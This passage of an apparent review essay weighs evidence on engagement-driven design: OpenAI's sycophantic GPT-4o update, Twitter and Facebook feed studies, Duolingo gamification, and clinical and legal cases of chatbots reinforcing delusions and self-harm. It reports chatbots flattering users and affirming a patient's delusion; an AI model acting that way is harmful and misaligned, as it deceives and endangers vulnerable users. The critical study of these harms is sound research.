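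The update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, more use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is

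w × main signal + (1 − w) × ratings,

where w is the weight on the main signal. With a weight of 0.8, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.74. With a weight of 0.7, the flattering reply wins by the same margin. Neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply, but training now favours flattery.

The ratings' contribution is uncertain because OpenAI says only that they "likely" amplified the shift, and it has not published a version of the model trained without them. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of its training, so the update may have increased their influence rather than introduced them. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

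OpenAI's checks before release failed in different ways. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, the people who tried the new version liked it. This result was almost inevitable, because the test relied on ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and so measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the test results instead.

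Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighing long-term satisfaction deals with flattery that people come to dislike, but it may miss people like those in Sharma and colleagues' study who went on approving of a false belief. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025 and reports that it was less sycophantic and better at avoiding emotional reliance.

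The episode is unusually good evidence because OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and explained what it had changed. However, the episode concerns users' approval, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the company trained the model to lengthen conversations.

### Social-media feeds

Social networks have optimised for engagement for longer than chatbots have, and researchers have compared the posts their algorithms show with the posts users want. A feed algorithm predicts how a user will respond to each post and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet and spending two minutes on it.

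Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, what its author felt, how it made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see more like it.

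The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations. They also made readers slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that good feelings bring users back. The political tweets the algorithm selected worsened readers' opinion of the other political side.

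Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet readers said they wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than the latest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the political tweets it chose less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what readers said they wanted, and for political tweets it was misleading.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the tweets by what each person had said they wanted, which made the feed less angry, less partisan and less hostile to political opponents. Partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking tweets by what people say they want can therefore give them a more flattering picture of their own side.

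The study by Milli and colleagues covered only a few moments of reading and does not show lasting harm. It cites large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing how posts were ranked for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. Participants in the Milli study were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Facebook had experimented on its users' emotions much earlier, in January 2012. For one week, it hid some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. In 2014 Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results for 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the other group did the reverse. The effects were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations, and the words people post are a poor measure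 of their mood. The experiment is better known for the protest that followed over Facebook's failure to ask users for consent beyond its general terms.

Of the products discussed so far, Duolingo's reminder algorithm is the most like a social media feed, because it also picks from ready-made items according to how people respond. Generative chatbots are less like a feed because they write their own replies. The subject matter also differs, since much of the anger on Twitter came from politics, which rarely comes up in a mathematics lesson. Unpleasant feelings are also harder to interpret in therapy, where a patient may have to feel anxious to get better.

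The method would carry over to learning apps better than the results would. Researchers could collect a month of Duolingo's reminders, ask learners which ones they would want to receive, and compare the algorithm's choices with reminders picked at random. This would test the company's impression that people mostly welcome the reminders. Learners might still ask for whatever is easiest, so the researchers would also have to test the learners' Spanish.

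## Surveys, interviews and case reports

Surveys and interviews can record how it feels to come last on a school app's class leaderboard, which an audit that counts the app's badges and countdown timers cannot. Doctors, journalists and lawyers have gathered accounts of much more serious harm, mostly from users of general-purpose chatbots and companion apps.

### Pupils' accounts of school technology

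The Digital Futures for Children centre, run jointly by the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, heard from 20 teachers and more than 450 children in 11 UK schools. 5Rights Foundation's *Social media–style design is already in the classroom, new research finds* (2026) gives the interim findings. Schools often displayed rankings and behaviour scores to the whole class. Children said this left them stressed, anxious and afraid that others would see them as "bad". Advertisements in free services interrupted their work, and some children had to manage subscriptions or free trials without fully understanding the cost. Children also described monitoring software that can take screenshots and flag content, and said that adults rarely explained what it recorded or who could see the results.

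Only some of these complaints concern manipulation. An advertisement can break a child's concentration without persuading her of anything. A public ranking is closer to manipulation because it works through fear of embarrassment. The interim findings don't give the number of children who made each complaint or distinguish an app's design from a teacher's decision to show everyone the scores.

The 5Rights Foundation campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology and released the findings while Parliament was debating a social media ban for children. According to its *5Rights and the Digital Futures for Children Centre drives transformation in EdTech*, members of the House of Lords had already used the project's first research in a debate on standards for classroom software. The press release lists no benefits among its key findings, although the foundation's *UK government declines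 to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* calls the overall picture "mixed and uneven". A conference paper that appears to come from the same project, *THE IMPACT OF EDTECH ON CHILDREN’S LEARNING AND RIGHTS* (2026), is more balanced. It draws on more than 300 children aged 6 to 18, who said that technology could motivate them and help them stay organised but disliked intimidating visuals and poor feedback from AI.

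The charity promised the final research for spring 2026, but the full report on the children's accounts does not seem to have come out. In July the centre instead published a review of 56 earlier reviews. LSE's *Researchers find major gaps in evidence on educational technology in schools* (2026) reports that existing research had focused overwhelmingly on attainment and far less on wellbeing, motivation and confidence. *New research on EdTech and children's rights*, a later announcement by the centre's director, Livingstone, includes that review but not the consultation. For now, the interim findings are weak evidence of how common these experiences are, and few better-designed studies have examined the subject.

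### Duolingo users who chased points

Duolingo users have described how rewards can displace the learning they are meant to encourage. In *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022) studied what they call gamification misuse. Gamification means adding game features such as points, badges and leaderboards to something that is not a game. Misuse happens when people become so fixed on the rewards that their learning suffers. The researchers analysed 357 posts and more than 30,000 comments written on Duolingo's forums between 2012 and 2021, then interviewed 15 adults. Duolingo has since redesigned its app, so some of the complaints are out of date.

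One interviewee said that after many nights of collecting points, she saw real learning as an obstacle to doing well in the game. Another had cheated to climb the leaderboard and found that without cheating he got most of his Chinese answers wrong. A forum user described practising until three in the morning and straining a wrist and shoulder. Someone else wrote that their brother had abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak.

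Many complaints concerned the leagues, in which Duolingo grouped 30 learners each week and demoted those with too few points. One learner fell out of the top league after scoring 800 points in a week, although the app described a goal of 50 points a day, or 350 a week, as "extreme". Learners could therefore meet that goal every day and still be demoted, which gave them a reason to look for easy points.

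Some users suspected that Duolingo had designed the leagues to exploit their dislike of losing what they had earned, while others blamed their own competitiveness. Neither explanation is reliable, since people may blame an app to excuse themselves, or blame themselves for a response that the app's designers had tested and chosen. But the interviews show what people thought they were doing when they opened the app, which usage records cannot. Some noticed only later that they had stopped trying to learn, so a questionnaire at the end of a session would have been too early to detect this.

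The study can't show how many learners have such experiences. Although the researchers searched the forums for 29 terms, including "cheat", "harmful" and "useless", only about 21% of the complaints or comments they found were about misuse. They interviewed only people who said they had misused gamification. The study had no comparison group, so some of these learners might have stayed up just as late playing an ordinary video game.

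### People who say chatbots help them

Chatbot users often describe the bond itself as the benefit. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* summarises research by Skjuve and colleagues, who followed users of a social chatbot over time. The users came to trust it more, told it more about themselves and felt that it knew them. *Tool or Companion?* cites studies in several countries in which people who were more attached to a chatbot also reported more emotional support and less loneliness. These correlations don't show that attachment helped, partly because surveys of users miss people who tried a chatbot and stopped.

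In *"It happened to be the perfect thing"* (2024), Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who used generative chatbots such as ChatGPT for their mental health. Many said they could speak to the chatbot without being judged, and some said it had improved their relationships or helped them through a loss. Some were upset when safety rules cut a conversation short, because it felt like rejection at a bad moment. Making a chatbot withdraw whenever a user is distressed might therefore reduce one risk but leave some people feeling abandoned.

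Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and reported in 2024 that 3% of them credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve the same attention and caution as accounts of harm. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and nobody knows what the students would have done without the app. The survey also could not include anyone who had died.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a "therapeutic misconception", in which displays of empathy lead people to overestimate a chatbot's ability to treat them. A user with this misconception might sincerely report that the chatbot had helped, and put off seeing a doctor. A survey about "mental health chatbots" would also miss some users. According to the psychiatrist Laura Erickson-Schroth, quoted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, many young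 people ask chatbots about things that affect their mental health without thinking of it as mental health use.

Changes to a product sometimes reveal how strongly users have bonded with it. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users of AI companions grieved when a companion's personality was updated. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* treats distress at the sudden loss of a support service as a reaction one might expect, and partly as a consumer protection issue. Grief does not show that the bond was unhealthy, since patients also grieve when a good therapist retires. It also does not settle the dispute over attachment and addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds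 with them but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

### Delusions and suicidal crises

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Journalists use "AI psychosis" for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot, but it is not a medical diagnosis. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* calls the evidence on psychosis sparse and cites one clinical case in which psychosis first appeared around a period of immersive chatbot use.

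In 2025, Pierre and colleagues published the case of a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic before she came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs include replies assuring her that she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. She recovered with treatment, then relapsed some months later, again after losing sleep and using the chatbot.

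Doctors have more reason to suspect that an exposure caused a problem when the problem disappears after the exposure stops and returns after it resumes. In this case the sleep loss and the chatbot use resumed together, so the relapse can't show which of them mattered. The logs do show that the chatbot's replies supported the delusion, which the patient's memory alone could not have established.

*Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people, suggests how this could happen. A user mentions a suspicion, and a chatbot that tends to agree treats it as plausible. The user returns with more confidence and detail, and the next reply builds on them. People may be at greater risk if an illness already affects how they revise their beliefs, or if they are so isolated that nobody else questions the idea. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*,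 clinicians describe a minority of users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, as well as less obvious harms that seldom make the news, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people.

The largest clinical source is a Danish study in which the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that in some of these records they found instances in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. Medical notes give an incomplete picture because doctors record chatbot use only if it comes up and seems relevant. Since all the patients were already ill, the study provides little evidence about healthy users. Fortune (2026) reports Østergaard's warning that chatbots are designed to target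 the most vulnerable people, but health records contain no evidence about what designers intended.

Press reports cover more deaths but are even less representative. Chung and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested a programming tutor in Taipei, studied media coverage of psychiatric harm. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* reports totals of 71 news articles and 36 cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* adds that most of the people were male, that many had used a chatbot for hours a day, and that the time before the crisis ranged from under 48 hours to months. The most severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. This pattern may come from the choice of stories, because an editor is more likely to report a teenager's suicide than a middle-aged man's stay in hospital. Chung and colleagues conclude that media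 reports cannot establish causality.

Coverage in October 2026 made the evidence look newer than it was. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reported on a paper from Northeastern University London and King's College London that links extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms and self-harm. However, the paper draws on existing research, and it also acknowledges benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. Readers who add up the cases in several such papers risk counting the same death more than once. In the case table of *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, "Case 13" is Chung's entire study and "Case 14" is a review of 60 other studies.

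Even an accurate count would not show how many of these crises a chatbot had caused. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, a chatbot with 100 million users would see 25,000 new cases among its users every year even if it harmed nobody. People in distress are also especially likely to turn to chatbots, which would raise the number further. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare similar people who differed in their chatbot use before any of them became ill. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly describes dependence as documented in some groups but not yet measured as an effect on the population.

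Randomised trials are too small to find rare harms. If a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 chatbot users would have about an 82% chance of including no cases. Most trials of therapy chatbots would be even less likely to detect the harm, because they are smaller and often exclude people at risk of suicide. A few well-documented cases can therefore alert researchers to a danger that every trial has missed, but someone must then investigate how often it occurs.

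### What courts have decided

Lawsuits can establish more than press reports, but a complaint contains only one side's case. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. His death is a matter of record, and the complaint quotes his conversations with the company's characters. She alleges that the product's design caused his death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would justify a claim, so the decision did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, which leaves the question of cause undecided.

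In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it and his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Chat logs can show what each side wrote, but lawyers choose which passages to quote, and even a complete log doesn't record what else was happening in the user's life.

Open Forum reports that jurors in Los Angeles held Meta and YouTube liable for a user's mental distress, which the jurors traced to addictive features of the platforms. It describes the wrongful death cases against chatbot companies as allegations. The Los Angeles verdict found that design harmed a particular person, but it does not estimate how many other users the same features harmed, and it concerned social media, not chatbots.

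Court cases can also reveal internal documents that users have no way of seeing. The 5Rights Foundation reports that American court documents show that Google treated schools as a "pipeline of future users". This is good evidence of a commercial aim, though it doesn't show that any classroom product manipulated a child. In a case about a tutoring or therapy app, such documents could include A/B test results and any record of harm that staff noticed before release.
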